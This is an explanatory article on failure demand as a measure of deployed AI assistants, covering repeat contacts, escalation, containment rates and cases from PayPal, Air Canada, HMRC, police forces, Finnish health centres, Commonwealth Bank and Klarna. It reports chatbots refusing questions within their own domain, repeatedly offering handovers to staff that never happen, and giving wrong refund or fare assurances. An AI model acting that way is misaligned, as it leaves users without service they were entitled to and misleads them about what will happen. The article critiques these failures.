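# Failure demand as a measure of whether deployed AI assistants meet users' needs

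## What is failure demand, and what counts as it for an AI assistant?

Failure demand is the work an organisation receives because it failed to do something, or to do it right, for the person it serves. Its counterpart is value demand, the demand that a service exists to meet. John Seddon, a British occupational psychologist and management consultant, developed the idea of failure demand after listening to calls at a telephone sales business in the 1980s. British councils, police forces and health services have since used it to ask how much of their workload they create themselves. Companies and public bodies that now use AI assistants to respond to people can likewise ask how many of those contacts happen only because something went wrong before.

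*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account in July 2026. With $125 at stake, she asked the company's AI assistant for help. It could not process her request but offered to connect her to a person. Pollick typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer word for word. It made the offer four times in all, and although she kept accepting, no person ever joined the chat.

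PayPal is the operator here, the organisation that deploys an assistant and sets its instructions and powers. Pollick's first message was value demand, since a payment company exists partly to help customers whose money has gone. Her second "Yes" was failure demand because she was asking again for something she had already accepted. She wanted an escalation, the handover of a conversation from an AI system to a human. All her repeats fell inside one chat, but if she had closed the window and tried again the next morning, the new chat would have been a repeat contact. A company that judges its assistant by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a handover, would count her chat as a success.

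### Three days at Dec Direct

In the mid-1980s, Dec Direct sold computer equipment over the phone, then a radical idea. Mike Swalwell, who ran it, wanted more revenue, and a consultant had advised him to pay agents a bonus on any sale above, say, £100. Seddon (2009), also a consultant, recalls in *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)* that he thought this was bad advice, because agents would hunt for large orders and neglect other customers. He suggested finding out why customers called.

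The study consisted of listening to calls for three days, and about half of the calls were about poor service. One customer had ordered a green item and received a red one, another could not understand the bill, and others had faulty equipment or an incompatible component. Seddon suggested to Swalwell that sending out the right goods would stop these calls and free the agents to sell, and that customers who were already happy would be more willing to listen to a salesperson.

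The figure of "about half" is Seddon's own recollection some two decades later, and his firm sells the method that grew out of the story. Walley, Found and colleagues (2019) retell the story with "most" calls instead of half in *Failure demand*, an independent academic assessment. The exact share matters less than the mistake the calls exposed. According to Walley and colleagues, managers had treated everything that came in as demand, and so missed a chance to reduce their staff's workload and improve the service at the same time.

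### The definition and its edges

Seddon defines failure demand as demand that arises from a "failure to do something or do something right for the customer". Value demand is "what the service exists to provide", in the words of his publisher, Triarchy Press. Seddon took seven years to settle on his definition of failure demand. According to the page on *failure demand* from his firm, Vanguard Consulting, he first described the concept in his 1992 book *I Want You to Cheat*, where he called it "demand we don't want".

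The definition covers failures of omission, where the organisation did not do something at all, as when PayPal's assistant never made the handover, and failures of commission, where it did something wrongly. The Open University's free course *Capacity and demand management* gives examples of both from tenants ringing a council about repairs. "I'm still waiting for…" points to a failure of omission, and a complaint that a repair was not done properly points to one of commission. Walley and colleagues class a tenant's first request for a plumber as true demand, their term for value demand, and the later call to ask when the plumber is coming as failure demand.

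A well-known chatbot case is an example of failure by commission. A passenger named Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same message linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduced rate afterwards. The wrong answer had led to a second contact about the same problem.

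Contacts that go well are harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant "Where is my order?" and is quickly and correctly told that the parcel is at the depot and should arrive on Thursday. This is failure demand even though the customer leaves satisfied, since they had to ask only because the parcel was late or nobody had said when it would come. Seddon calls it a common error to count such contacts as value demand on the grounds that the organisation dealt with them. His own example is an applicant who asks how far a planning application has got. Staff can answer, but in an ideal world the call would not have happened. Status questions are also among the easiest to automate, so an operator could answer thousands of them a day, and leave customers satisfied, without delivering anything sooner.

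Not every such question results from a failure. Someone who asks on the second day of a promised five-day delivery may just be impatient. In *Could the concept of failure demand help improve the NHS?*, Turner, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) treat this as a basic difficulty with the concept, since it is unclear whose idea of value decides what counts as failure and how to tell an unmet need from an unmet expectation. They found no clear, shared definition in health care, so attempts to measure failure demand there rarely measure the same thing.

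Failure demand can also include a person's first contact, if the organisation could have prevented the problem behind it. Seddon counts many reports of potholes as failure demand because a council can predict where potholes will appear. By the same reasoning, even Pollick's first message might qualify, if PayPal could have foreseen the theft and stopped it. Turner and colleagues warn that a definition this wide would include virtually all demand for health care and stop being useful. They count only demand that arises within or between services because the need was not met effectively the first time. This narrower definition also suits AI assistants. It includes contact that follows a bad answer and contact that follows a late parcel, though the assistant is responsible only for the first.

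### Rework under another name?

Some of Seddon's readers questioned whether failure demand was a new idea. On CustomerThink, a site about customer management, Graham Hill commented that it was "by no means new" and that he had learned the same tools in service-quality work in the 1980s. Another reader asked how it differed from rework, one of the forms of waste identified by Taiichi Ohno of Toyota. IBM had studied the costs of its own poor quality in the 1960s. Seddon himself credits the quality theorist W. Edwards Deming with the advice to find out what goes wrong predictably, and Triarchy Press describes Seddon's method as an adaptation of Deming, Ohno and the Toyota Production System.

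Rework and failure demand are different things, though Hill has a good case on originality. A factory that repairs a faulty gearbox before it leaves the line has done rework. Failure demand starts when a customer has to bring the gearbox back. Turner and colleagues, who take the sceptics' point seriously, make a similar distinction. They note that the usual lists of waste classify what a supplier does, while failure demand starts from people's reasons for asking. An AI system that corrects an error in its draft before displaying the answer has used some computing time. If the user reads the faulty draft and has to write back, the user's new message is failure demand.

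### Repeat contact, escalation and correction work

Three signals can point to failure demand around an AI assistant, and they differ in who bears the consequences of the failure and who can notice it.

A repeat contact is a further contact by the same person about the same issue within a set period, the return window, which is often three or seven days. *Decision support framework for mitigating failure demand in healthcare* (Timonen, Kozlova and colleagues, 2026) describes how unsatisfactory or incomplete service can bring customers back for the same service, adding to the demand on it. The user loses time, and the operator spends money handling one problem twice. The user knows this is a second attempt, but the operator can tell only if its records link the two contacts, which is difficult when the first was a chat and the second a phone call. Some complaints are made elsewhere and don't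 appear in the chatbot's logs. For example, Jason Wagner cancelled a $3,519 holiday after Expedia's chatbot assured him of a full refund, and got half his money back. His complaint appeared in a consumer newsletter, in Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?*

In October 2026 New York City proposed a rule on automated customer service. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on the proposal, explains that businesses would have to count interactions with customers who had used the system in the preceding 72 hours. As described, the count would not distinguish customers who return with the same problem from those who return with a new one. It would include a customer who checks a balance on Monday and reports a lost card on Wednesday, and it would also have included Pollick if she had tried again the next day.

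In an escalation, the operator pays for a member of staff, and the user has to wait and often explain everything again. Both can see it happen, and the operator's system normally logs it. Its meaning is less clear than that of a repeat contact. If a bank lets only its staff approve refunds, the assistant is right to pass a refund request to a clerk. An escalation is evidence of failure when the assistant should have been able to settle the matter, or when the user struggled to get the handover. The logs don't include escalations that users ask for but never get.

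The New York proposal addresses that gap as well. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that it would require businesses to disclose their automated systems and let customers talk to a person instead. Samuel Levine, the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, told reporters that companies had hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and block refunds, and that he feared AI would make this worse. *Chatbots Behaving Badly* points out that the records required by the rule would show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person then corrected the charge.

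Correction work is the time that users, colleagues or staff spend checking, repairing or redoing what an assistant produced. It is the hardest of the three to see from outside. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of conversation records, calls a failure visible when the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the assistant or restating the original request. It calls a failure invisible when the output was wrong or inadequate and the user did not catch it or react. Only visible failures leave a trace in the chat. If a user copies a flawed summary into a document and spends twenty minutes fixing it there, the developer has no record of the correction and the employer can't distinguish it from ordinary work.

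Strictly speaking, that user's twenty minutes are not failure demand, because no organisation has received a new request. Failure demand arises when the flawed summary reaches a colleague, who has to ask for a better one. People lose time in both cases, however, and an organisation can easily overlook that loss, as happens in the health service. One patient quoted by The Health Foundation, a British charity, had spent hours on the phone trying to get an MRI scan, and knew exactly where in the hospital the request was stuck. Turner and colleagues note that NHS metrics do not capture such hours. A participant in their workshop said that sparing patients this effort would "just look like a cost rather than a productivity gain". An operator that pays to make its assistant's answers more reliable may likewise see the expense in its accounts but not the time its users save.

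Some people whose needs are not met give up without returning, escalating or correcting anything. A post on CustomerThink proposed including them by widening the definition of failure demand to any "act, or non-act" of a customer whose desired outcomes are not met. The motive is sound, but "silent failure" is a better name for these cases, because someone who has given up makes no demand and a count of contacts cannot include them.

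### Service assistants and general-purpose assistants

The concept of failure demand is easiest to apply to a service assistant, one that answers on behalf of an organisation, such as a bank's chatbot or a tax office's phone agent, because staff can compare each contact with the organisation's purpose. A customer who writes to the bank twice in three days about the same blocked card almost certainly got a bad answer the first time.

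There is no such yardstick for a general-purpose assistant, which people use for many kinds of task and which has no single service organisation behind it. Someone who opens one thirty times in a week may be getting thirty useful answers. Even a return to the same subject proves little. A person who asks for a third version of a speech may be repairing two bad drafts, or may have needed to read them to work out what to say. Turner and colleagues find the same problem in medicine, where they say that distinguishing failure demand from legitimate iterative care takes judgement and is hard to measure cleanly. The bare count of returns is therefore nearly useless for general-purpose assistants. The evidence has to come from whether users restate a request, point out an error or redo the work themselves, during the conversation or after it.

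### Misalignment, ratings and benchmarks

In the study of failure demand, "misalignment" means a gap between what a system does and what its user needs. In writing on AI safety, the word often refers to a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. PayPal's assistant was misaligned with Pollick's need in the first sense, which does not require the assistant to have had any aim of its own. *LCAM* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failures in conversation, defines alignment in a related way, as a calibrated fit among the system's behaviour, the user's goals, the demands of the task and the norms of the setting. The fit can fail because the system gives too little support or too much.

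*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) assesses the helpfulness of 593 actual answers from an assistant. The most common fault in the answers that fell short was refusing to answer a question within the assistant's own domain, such as one about training in basic computer skills. Someone who gets that refusal still needs the training and has to ask again or ask someone else.

Operators and developers more often judge assistants by satisfaction ratings and benchmarks. A satisfaction rating is a score, often from one to five, that a user gives after an interaction. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks can also measure more than task completion. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) scores the needs of simulated users separately and finds that an assistant can complete a task without meeting those needs. Repeat contacts and much correction work come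 after either score, sometimes days later, and often through a different channel.

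## How is failure demand counted, and what have call centres and public services found?

There are two main ways to count failure demand. Staff can listen to a sample of contacts and judge why each customer got in touch, or software can search the records for customers who came back. Listening shows why people made contact, but it takes a lot of staff time. Software can cover every conversation an AI assistant has, but it detects only repeat contacts, and only if the records link a customer's contacts to each other.

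### Sorting contacts by hand

Seddon's consultancy listens to contacts over a short period and notes what each customer wants, in the customer's own terms. The team groups similar requests, decides whether each group is value demand or failure demand, and counts the requests in each. Managers can then look for the causes of the largest failure groups. The customer's wording matters because an organisation's own codes can hide the difference between value and failure demand. A council's phone system might file a first request for a plumber, a missed appointment and a botched repair under "repairs".

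In the best-known count of this kind, Seddon's own team classified 1,200 calls to a council housing service, most of them from tenants who needed repairs. According to the Open University, 80% of the calls were failure demand, as were all the most common types of call. Workers had come when the tenant was out, left a job unfinished, or not come at all.

A caller's words do not always show whether a call is failure demand. Morris and Walley (2021), in *Implementing failure demand reduction as part of a demand management strategy*, reproduce a two-week count from Cheshire police, who sorted their calls into seven groups. One group, "Can I have an update?", made up 13% of calls and looks like failure demand. Requests for advice or information made up another 14% and may or may not be failure demand. Some of those callers had a new question, and others may have been trying to understand an earlier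 answer. To tell them apart, someone has to look up what happened before the call.

In March 2017, twelve officers from Gloucestershire Constabulary, another English police force, re-examined 534 non-urgent incidents from the first two weeks of February. For each incident, an officer listened to the original call, read the logs and traced what the police had done and how it ended. The officer then recorded 67 details on a form, including any repeat visits or calls and the service the caller should ideally have had. *Service quality in policing*, an earlier paper by Walley and Jennison-Phillips on the same sample, reports that reviewing a single incident could take an hour.

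The officers found failure demand in 168 incidents, or 32%. The worst case began when a suspected shoplifter assaulted a shop assistant and fled, leaving behind her own handbag with her identity card in it. The police did not come before the shop shut. The suspect returned twice to ask for the bag, and the shop called the police again. Eleven days after the assault, no officer had collected the bag or arrested anyone.

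The same forms also yield two other figures, and a manager could truthfully report any of the three. The 534 incidents needed 815 actions from the police, such as giving advice or collecting evidence, and failures added 353 more. Failure demand was 30% of all actions, or 66 extra actions for every 100 incidents.

The officers also graded how well the police had met each caller's needs. They judged 76% of the incidents without failure demand fully satisfactory, compared with 58% of those with it. Since the same officers made both judgements about an incident, one may have influenced the other.

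Two people may classify the same contact differently, and few studies check whether they do. In Gloucestershire, all twelve officers assessed the same five incidents. Morris and Walley report that the officers did not differ in their assessment of repeated activity, though the less experienced ones varied more in how urgent they thought a call was. This is encouraging, but five incidents is a small test, and the officers had trained together and discussed their decisions after every session. They were also looking mainly for repeats that would appear in a log. Deciding whether a first contact was preventable, as with Seddon's predictable potholes, takes more judgement.

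### Linking contacts by software

Counting repeat contacts requires knowing who made each contact, what it was about and when. The software identifies the person from an account or phone number, and the issue from a code that staff enter or a program that reads the text. For each contact, it then checks whether the same person had already made contact about the same issue within the return window. The repeat rate is the number of repeats divided by the number of contacts.

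Each of these choices changes the count. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a missing refund on Monday and phones about it on Wednesday. The customer uses the chatbot to change an address on Friday, then phones about the refund again the following Tuesday. Two of the four contacts are repeats about an unsolved problem, but the count can range from zero to three.

| Rule for counting a repeat | Repeats found |
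|---|---|
| Same issue, three days, all channels | 1 |
| Same issue, seven days, all channels | 2 |
| Any issue, seven days, all channels | 3 |
| Same issue, seven days, chatbot only | 0 |
| Any issue, seven days, chatbot only | 1 |

The last rule is the most misleading, because the only contact it counts as a repeat is the one about the change of address. An operator that looked only at its chatbot's logs would miss both phone calls about the refund.

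A short window for counting repeat contacts misses failures that take longer to appear. If an assistant promises a refund within ten days, the customer has no reason to complain before the eleventh. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has used windows of three and seven days, and neither would link that complaint to the original chat. A longer window would, but it would also count more contacts about new problems unless the software matches issues well. Matching is hard because a label as broad as "account" groups a forgotten password with a disputed fee. Narrow labels can split one problem in two if the chatbot files it under "refund" and the phone agent files it under "late payment".

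People with an unresolved problem also tend to try every contact channel they can find. A post by the Strategy Unit, the group behind Turner and colleagues' review of the NHS, gives an example. Its author had booked two single hotel rooms through an app but ended up sharing a twin room with a friend. The author sent an email, sent the same message three times in the app, and tried an AI assistant twice before speaking to a person, whose solution was to send an email. Unless the company's systems link these attempts, they may look like several customers with one problem each.

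Even with perfect records, the two methods count different things. A customer who asks once why a parcel is late creates failure demand without making a repeat contact. If a bank's assistant asks a customer for a form, sending it in is a second contact about the same issue, though nothing went wrong. Repeat contacts are best used as a place to look for failure demand, and someone still has to read a sample to find out how many qualify.

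### Five Finnish health centres

Timonen and colleagues used a quicker version of the first method. From 3 to 14 June 2024, staff at five public health centres in one Finnish region ticked a form after each phone call to record whether it was failure demand and, if so, what type. The researchers based the form on earlier studies and the organisation's data, and the centres helped to refine it.

On average, 42% of calls were failure demand, but the share ranged from 18% at one centre to 63% at another. Timonen and colleagues suggest that differences in how the centres manage their work may explain this range. Staff may also have used the form differently, and the study reports no check on whether they classified calls consistently. The organisation's board had already recognised failure demand as a problem there, so the centres were not a random sample.

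The form had ten categories: appointments, advice, service guidance, prescriptions, call requests, technical problems, inquiries, contact, "other", and further reasons added by the centres. Advice accounted for 30% of the failure demand, mostly because patients needed more information or instructions to deal with their problem. Appointments accounted for 19%, often because none were available and the patient had to call again later. Another 15% fell under "contact", which included patients using several channels at once to solve one problem. Some of them had already got help elsewhere by the time a nurse called back.

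The most common type was a callback that the patient did not answer. The centres tried each callback only once, so a patient who missed it had to ring again and rejoin the queue. Even if the patient could be blamed for missing the callback, it was reasonable to count the second call as failure demand, because a different rule might have prevented it.

From the two weeks of calls, the organisation estimated that the five centres spend about 18,600 of their roughly 46,300 phone hours a year on failure demand, or 40%. At the centre with the highest share, failure demand took up 5,274 of 8,377 hours. These totals leave out the time staff spend writing up cases and consulting colleagues, so they may be too low. But they also assume that two weeks in June represent the whole year, which is doubtful for a health service.

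The study also shows why the most frequent failure may not be the best one to fix first. Timonen and colleagues modelled two remedies and assumed each would remove about 30% of the calls it targeted. Better written instructions for patients paid for themselves in every run of the simulation. Texting patients before a callback lost money in more than half of the runs, even though missed callbacks were the most common failure. A missed callback takes little staff time, so preventing one saved only about €7.50, compared with €25 for an advice call. Nobody has yet observed these savings, and the 30% is a guess. The model also leaves out the benefit to patients of not queueing twice.

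### HMRC's 72%

HMRC, the British tax authority, estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023-24 were failure demand, up from 65% in 2018-19, according to *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. HMRC was receiving calls at a rate of about 36.5 million a year, which implies about 26 million failure demand calls a year.

HMRC uses Seddon's definition but applies it broadly. It counts calls that result from its own delays, errors and poor processes, as well as calls that follow customers' errors, calls from people who want reassurance, and calls from people chasing a reply before HMRC's deadline has passed. For example, HMRC aims to deal with most letters within 15 working days, but if a taxpayer writes about a repayment and rings ten working days later, the call still counts as failure demand.

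HMRC lacks the data to exclude these calls and see what remains. It knows that at least 13% of all calls are from people chasing progress, but it doesn't know how many fall into the other categories. The auditors recommended that HMRC measure the failure demand it causes separately from the failure demand its customers cause.

The increase from 65% to 72% is also hard to interpret because customers were taking more of their simple questions online, which left a higher proportion of problems among the calls. Total calls fell from 45.4 million in 2019-20 to about 36.5 million. If the 65% still held in 2019-20, the number of failure-demand calls fell by around three million while their share went up. HMRC expects the share to keep rising as more simple questions move online. Any operator that gives its easy questions to an AI assistant should expect the same on its phone lines, and would do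 better to track the number of failure-demand calls than the percentage.

HMRC's service did get worse by other measures. The average wait to speak to an adviser rose from five minutes in 2018-19 to nearly 23 minutes in 2023-24. That year, HMRC found that advisers had not fully followed procedure in 34% of the calls and letters it checked. The National Audit Office thought this might lead to more follow-up queries.

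HMRC separately judged that 66% of calls were avoidable because the customer could have used an online service. This differs from failure demand, since someone who rings to check a tax code may simply prefer the phone. The two groups add up to 138% of calls, so at least 38% of calls fall into both. The 66% figure doesn't account for whether callers were able to use the online service.

In HMRC's exit surveys for the first 11 months of 2023-24, 83% of people who had used a digital service were satisfied, compared with 43.5% of those who had phoned and 63% of callers who got through to an adviser. Digital services deal with simpler matters and have no queue, so the gap does not prove that they meet needs better. Only about 5% of digital users answered the survey, and they were self-selected.

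The auditors also tested HMRC's digital assistant, a chatbot launched in 2020 that directs people to guidance and can sometimes pass them to an adviser on webchat. In November 2023 they asked it 53 questions on six taxes and benefits. It recognised 34 and fully resolved about half of the 53. For the other half, which included questions about tax on several jobs and on income from abroad, a customer would probably have needed an adviser. The auditors resolved more of the questions, 79%, by searching HMRC's online guidance themselves. In 20 of the unresolved cases, they found no guidance on how to get further help.

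The auditors chose the questions to illustrate common issues and did not draw them from real traffic, so "half" is not an estimate of how often the assistant fails its users. We also can't infer much from it about current assistants built on large language models. But the test let the auditors check whether the assistant answered a question, which they could not have learned from HMRC's own records. HMRC reported that 66% of the assistant's users in 2022-23 had not asked for a webchat adviser, but it had no way of knowing whether those people had got an answer.

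HMRC also has a return-window measure, the share of people who use its app or online tax account and do not phone within seven days. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts it at 97.4%, up from 93.8% in 2022-23. This is compatible with 72% failure demand because the 97.4% is a share of online users, while the 72% is a share of calls. If a service has ten million online visits and 2.6% of them lead to a call, it receives 260,000 calls, all of which could be failure demand.

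The 97.4% figure is also generous. Many people open the app only to check something, such as their National Insurance number, and have no reason to ring afterwards. The measure leaves out anyone who writes a letter, and an earlier version examined by the National Audit Office covered calls to only five main helplines. Seven days is also a short window for a tax office, because it misses a customer who submits a form online and rings about it in the fourth week.

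Overall satisfaction in 2025-26 was 79.4%, and HMRC handled 85.1% of attempts to reach an adviser, up from 71.5% the year before. HMRC still believes that its digital services or guidance could have resolved around two thirds of the calls its advisers handle, close to the 66% of 2023-24, although the number of app users has doubled since then. HMRC is buying systems that will link its channels, which might eventually let it follow one problem from the app to the phone to the post.

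### General practice and the demand that nobody records

Failure demand can be counted only if someone records the contact. In British general practice, Walley and colleagues found that staff record the work they do, not the demand they receive. Many surgeries keep no record of patients who rang and could not get the appointment they wanted. Some of these patients call NHS 111, the advice line for urgent problems that are not emergencies. Between 45% and 55% of calls end with advice to see a GP or another primary care service, and the researchers think many of these callers rang because they could not get an appointment. Calls to 111 surge over Christmas, when surgeries close.

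GP surgeries can also create urgent demand by the way they book appointments. If a surgery keeps most of its appointments for same-day booking, a patient who needs to be seen within the week may have to present the problem as urgent. One of the 15 patients interviewed went to an emergency department after a heart operation because the advice line recommended it. About four days later, the GP surgery had no record of the visit. Walley and colleagues give no overall percentage for general practice, which is sensible because much of the demand is invisible.

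Turner and colleagues cite a GP-led analysis of 599 consultations at one large practice, which attributed 19% of them to failures of the system. They doubt that the finding can be generalised. The analysis also covers only patients who got a consultation, so it omits the clearest cases of failure demand, people who spent the morning on the phone and gave up.

Turner and colleagues also describe a study by James and colleagues (2024), who compared patients who had waited more than 18 weeks for planned treatment with similar patients who were not waiting. This meant they did not have to judge whether each contact was avoidable. Those on the waiting list used health services significantly more. Patients waiting for respiratory treatment made nearly 8,000 additional contacts with hospitals and other specialist services in a year. A fair comparison is difficult to find, however, because people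 on a waiting list may be sicker in ways that the records do not show.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Service | What was counted | Who decided | Failure demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council housing repairs | 1,200 calls | Seddon's consultancy | 80% |
| HMRC, 2023-24 | Phone calls | HMRC | 72% |
| Finnish health centres | Phone calls over two weeks | Staff who took the calls | 42% (18% to 63%) |
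| Gloucestershire police | 534 non-urgent incidents | Twelve officers | 32% |
| One GP practice | 599 consultations | GPs | 19% |

The services in this table counted different things, so the fourfold difference between the GP practice and the housing service doesn't show that the practice serves people four times as well. The practice counted patients who had already reached a doctor, whereas the housing service counted everyone whose call its staff took, including tenants chasing a repair. HMRC included customers' own mistakes. The Gloucestershire officers left out emergencies and counted incidents rather than calls, so a caller who rang four times about one burglary could count only once towards the 32%. HMRC's figure would also have been different if it had grouped its calls by problem.

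The people counting also had different interests, and the highest figure comes from the consultancy that sells the remedy. Seddon has also claimed that failure demand is 20% to 60% of all demand in financial services and up to 80% to 90% in councils and police forces. Q community's *From understanding demand to enabling system transformation in a GP consortium*, an announcement of a talk that Vanguard helped to give, puts failure demand at "up to 70% or more". The one detailed police count came to about 30%, far below Seddon's range for the police, though it used a narrower definition and covered only non-urgent calls. These differences don't show that the consultants' counts are wrong, because a firm may well be invited into the services that are in most trouble.

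In 2008 the British government tried to get comparable figures by telling councils to report their "avoidable contact" under five headings, which included calls to the wrong department and requests to explain a badly worded letter. It dropped the measure in 2010, and its public reasons were mainly the technical difficulty and cost of collecting the data.

A service can still compare its figure with its own earlier one if it keeps the same definition, unit and window. Sources disagree about how often to count. Seddon recommends an occasional snapshot, because he thinks continuous measurement leads managers to work on the reporting instead of the causes. A 2005 government report that favoured his method nevertheless plotted failure demand continuously on a control chart, a graph that separates real changes from ordinary variation. Continuous counting makes more sense for an AI assistant, since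 a new version can change thousands of answers at once.

### What happened when services acted on the count

The council housing service found that its repair crews had little control over their work. They needed too many approvals, could not easily get spare parts and had to follow a rigid schedule. The service then let crews ring tenants in advance, ask what the job would need and have parts delivered quickly. The Open University reports a "huge improvement" in quality and less demand, but gives no figures. The case comes from a paper that Seddon co-wrote.

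Other results have similar weaknesses. Cheshire police tried a new team structure after their two-week count and doubled the number of urgent incidents they reached in time, according to a chapter in a book from Seddon's own publisher. Vanguard and a group of 16 GP practices in Lincolnshire say their work on frail patients cut costs "radically", but Q community's announcement has no numbers to support this. *An Evaluation of Demand Management Practices in UK* looked at several police forces and found three that were measuring failure demand and trying to reduce it. Two of them had cut it significantly.

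The fullest account again comes from Gloucestershire, where the count had shown that the police force created much of its extra work by making callers wait. Call handlers gave each incident one of five grades of urgency, and the less urgent ones were delayed, so people rang again or were out when an officer came. Officers judged that the force could have settled 55% of the incidents during the first call. In July 2018 the force replaced the five grades with six ways of resolving a problem and set up a team to deal with incidents by phone.

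In the first full month, the force resolved 43% of incidents without sending anyone, up from 26% in the same month a year earlier. Scheduled visits fell by 65%. The share handled remotely later reached 55.1%, almost exactly matching the study's prediction.

But these measures show how the police responded, not whether callers had to ring again. Morris and Walley do not report a second count of failure demand to compare with the first 30%. Calls to the control room also fell, but they had already been falling, and Morris and Walley do not claim credit for it. They also found that at busy times the new phone team was merely logging many incidents and passing them on to local officers, so an incident could be recorded as "remote" while the caller was still waiting for help.

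The largest reductions in demand come from intensive support for a few people with complicated lives. Turner and colleagues mention a case in Gateshead, in northern England, where contacts with public services fell from 3,300 to 20 over two years. Such projects usually start with people in crisis, whose use of services would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. A larger evaluation of the Community Led Support programme, across 35 English sites, found smaller but consistent reductions. None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the redesigns caused.

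## What do closed chats and handovers to staff show?

Reviewing one incident could take a Gloucestershire officer an hour, whereas an AI assistant's software records whether each chat ended with a handover to staff. The share of chats that end without a handover is called the containment rate. Higgins, Widdows and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, call it one of the most common industry measures of how well such systems work. They worked at LivePerson, which sells customer service software, and they quote an estimate by the research firm Forrester that a containment rate of 25% was worth more than $13 million to one organisation over three years.

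Academic researchers have studied containment much less. Most research systems have no staff to hand users over to, so there is no containment to measure.

### Two sides of one number

The containment rate and the escalation rate always add up to 100%. If an assistant has 10,000 chats in a month and passes 2,000 of them to staff, its escalation rate is 20% and its containment rate is 80%. Neither figure depends on what happened to the users in the other 8,000 chats.

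That omission can lead an operator to choose the worse assistant. In the invented example below, assistant A passes fewer people to staff than assistant B, but more of its remaining users later phone about the same problem.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Handovers to staff | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 70% |
| Contained users who phone within a week | 2,400 | 700 |
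| Handed-over users who phone within a week | 100 | 150 |
| Total contacts for staff | 4,500 | 3,850 |

A manager who sees only the chat logs would choose A. Staff would then handle 17% more contacts than with B, and 2,500 customers would have to try again instead of 850. But if only 500 of A's contained users phoned, staff would handle 2,600 contacts and A would be the better choice. A's containment rate is 80% in both cases, so the manager cannot use it to decide between A and B.

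For some assistants, a high containment rate would be a sign of trouble. Higgins and colleagues sampled conversations from four of LivePerson's commercial chatbots, three of which had routing among their functions. One of those three, for a technology company, only routed customers, so it failed if a customer never got past it. Its conversations averaged just over two turns.

### When does a chat count as resolved?

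A supplier may prefer to report how many conversations its assistant resolved. This sounds closer to what users want, but the software needs a rule for deciding when a problem is solved. Four possible rules give different results for Pollick, who never reached a person at PayPal, and for Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about bereavement fares. The last column covers a user who got a correct answer and left without replying.

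| Rule for "resolved" | Pollick | Moffatt | User with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user confirms it | No | Only if he said so | No |
| The user stops replying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software judges the transcript | Probably no | Probably yes | Yes |
| No repeat contact in seven days | Yes, unless she tried again | Yes, unless he returned that week | Yes |

None of the rules gets all three cases right. Asking users to confirm misses many successes because most people ignore such questions, as they ignored HMRC's survey. Reading the transcript would probably reveal the PayPal assistant's repeated offers. But Air Canada's chatbot gave a clear and relevant answer, so a reader would have had to check the airline's policy to find the mistake.

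The most generous rule counts a conversation as resolved when the user stops replying. People stop replying when they have what they need, but also when they give up or decide to phone. If an operator pays its supplier for each resolved conversation, under this rule it also pays for customers who left in frustration, and then pays its own staff to help the ones who phone. Before comparing two suppliers' resolution rates, an operator should find out what share of each supplier's resolved conversations were counted only because the user stopped replying.

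### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bot triaged incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. ITPro reported that the bank argued it no longer needed the jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* attributes that figure to a statement from the Finance Sector Union, which quoted the bank's claim to dispute it.

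In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because it said the bank had repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes.

In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. Staff could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, managers also admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months.

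Even if the bot did remove 2,000 calls a week, that would hardly account for 45 jobs. Forty-five full-time employees work about 1,700 hours a week, or some 50 minutes for each of those calls. Few calls to a bank take that long, so the bank presumably had other reasons or expected larger savings later.

The two accounts of call volumes may also both be true. A bot could deal with 2,000 calls a week while the total rose by 3,000 for another reason, such as a change in interest rates. The bot could also have caused some of the increase, if callers it failed to help rang again. The bank did not publish its weekly call totals or how many callers rang back after speaking to the bot. Without the second figure, nobody outside the bank can tell whether the extra calls were failure demand. The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how many staff it needed, which is weaker evidence about the bot than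 headlines about a failed AI project suggest.

### Klarna's 25%

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% because its chatbot, built with OpenAI, made fewer errors than people did. It also said the chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. Fortune (2024) reported that conversations took two minutes on average, compared with 11 before.

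The 25% drop in repeat inquiries is the closest of these figures to a measure of failure demand, but Klarna published too little to interpret it. Klarna didn't say how soon a customer had to return to be counted, how it matched inquiries, or what the starting rate was. A 25% drop could be a fall from 20% of customers to 15%, or a much smaller improvement from 4% to 3%. Klarna also didn't say whether it counted people who left the chatbot and complained by phone or email. Repeat inquiries would also fall if some customers gave up, even if the service were no better.

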